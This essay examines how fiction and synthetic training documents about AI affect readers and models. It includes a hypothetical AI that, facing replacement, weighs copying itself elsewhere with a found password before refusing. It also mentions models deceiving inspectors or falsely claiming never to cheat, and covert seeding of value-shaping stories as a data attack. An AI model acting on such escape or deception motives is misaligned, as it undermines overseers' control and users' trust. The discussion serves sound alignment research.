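Developers can also keep material about dangerous AI in the training data and change how a model learns from it. Transformer reports that a filter works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problematic text, whereas a model trained with "good" and "bad" labels may recognise bad examples that nobody labelled. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes adding reflections, based on a charter of values, to source texts. A reflection fails the paper's checks if it ignores serious violence or deception in the source, whether that is a novel, a fan site or a news report. A model trained this way could learn about the world from a warning without treating the AI in it as a role model.

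### When readers and models need different stories

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that accounts of AI risk influence which problems institutions work on, what they fund and how they regulate. If so, a frightening story about an AI that deceives its inspectors might help bring about better inspections. But it would also give a model a detailed example of how to deceive inspectors.

A story about a trustworthy AI could give a model a good example while persuading voters that AI needs little regulation. The evidence for both effects is thin. *Robot and Frank* did not significantly change viewers' willingness to use a care robot, and experiments that train models on fiction have had mixed results.

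Harm to models is easier to prevent than harm to public understanding, because developers can leave a useful warning out of the training data but nobody can make the public forget a reassuring film. Authors writing for the public should therefore give priority to what the public will learn. Stories written for models can go directly to developers without being publicized. This judgement about priorities would be less convincing if developers refused to select their data.

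### An AI that is tempted and refuses

Suppose that in a novel, an AI called Wren runs a city's water supply. Wren learns that the city will replace it on Friday, and finds a password that would let it copy itself to another computer. It spends a chapter considering whether to use it, then reports the password and lets the replacement go ahead.

Some readers might learn that an AI could have both a motive and an opportunity to escape, while others might conclude that a well-made AI can be trusted with the password. The ending makes the second conclusion more likely, because nothing goes wrong and no human has to intervene. The author should test the story on readers before assuming they will take the intended lesson, since dystopian films with heroines did a poor job of teaching viewers about women's leadership.

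The chapter of deliberation is probably the most useful part for a model. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on examples of an AI refusing temptation helped only a little unless the AI also explained its ethical reasons. But the model in *Story Imprinting* picked up a dislike of spreadsheets from narration alone. If the narration shows Wren longing to escape even as Wren refuses, a model might learn the longing as well as the refusal, though this is only a guess.

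A novelist has good reason to include the longing, because an easy refusal makes a dull chapter and suggests that there was never any danger. The novelist could give the struggle to a human character instead. An engineer could read the records afterwards, realise that only Wren's judgement had prevented an escape, and spend the rest of the book fighting for a proper safeguard. The story would then warn readers while still showing a model a calm refusal with reasons. Nobody has tested a story like this on readers or models.

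### Honesty

A story can persuade without disclosing that it is meant to. If a company secretly pays for a novel about friendly AI, readers miss a good reason to be sceptical of it. Naming the sponsor solves that problem. Labelling the book as fiction is also honest, but it may not protect readers much, since readers in Green and Brock's study were influenced about equally whether a story was labelled as fiction or news.

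Honesty towards models is more complicated, because developers can train a model on false statements about itself. Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of document, including some that said Anthropic wants Claude to have a trait and others that said Claude has been observed to have it. The first kind is true if Anthropic does want the trait. The second may be false when written, even if training on it later makes it true. Hu and colleagues' documents about a Claude that never cheats raise the same problem. So does telling a model in a prompt that it is an angel-like being.

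People disagree about whether lying to a model can wrong it, but false training text can also mislead the model's users. A model trained on false claims that it never cheats may repeat them to users while cheating. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an eye condition that academics invented in 2024 and put in two obviously bogus papers online. Chatbots later told people seeking medical information that the condition was real. The chatbots may have found the papers through live search rather than training, but users were misled either way.

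Writers can avoid such lies by using fiction, because a story about an invented AI makes no claim about the real one. Kutasov and colleagues' stories were clearly fictional and still reduced misconduct. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested how well models learn false facts from synthetic documents, and found that it made little difference whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or absent. This suggests that writers don't need to make their documents look authoritative, though the study didn't test labelling them as fiction.

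### Who chooses the values

Nearly everyone wants AI to be honest, but people disagree about many other values that a story could teach. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes 2,500 synthetic documents meant to link an AI assistant's identity with compassion for sentient beings. The documents consistently show that considering animals' welfare leads to better results, such as greater efficiency, but never say that anyone should care about animals. The researchers kept the values implicit so that the model wouldn't just copy phrases, and they published their method. But if someone spread similar documents across the web without explanation, a person using a model trained on them would have no way to know why it favoured animals. The documents could also mislead the model about the trade-offs, since treating animals well is sometimes less efficient.

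Models can also pick up values from details that seem irrelevant. *Story Imprinting* used stories about whether future generations or people alive today should come first, with sweatshirts and cups showing each advocate's university. The model favoured future generations in 55% of its answers to open questions when their advocates had prestigious universities such as Yale, 28% when universities were assigned at random, and 21% when the other side had the prestigious universities. An author could therefore influence a model's position on a disputed moral question unintentionally, or do so deliberately and hide it from a reader who checked only the arguments.

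Open release partly addresses this concern. Anyone can inspect Silverbook's novels, and developers can choose whether to train on them. Askell and colleagues released Claude's constitution for free use by anyone, so outsiders can see which principles Anthropic's stories are meant to teach. But outsiders can't vote on those principles, and publishing the document doesn't show whether the stories teach them.

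Secretly seeding the web with stories meant to shape AI systems is harder to defend, even for a good cause. If the method could make AI systems kinder, it would work equally well for promoting a political party or a company's products, and developers would have to treat every unfamiliar collection of stories as a possible attack. An author who believes in a story's values loses little by labelling it, explaining its purpose and letting developers decide whether to use it.
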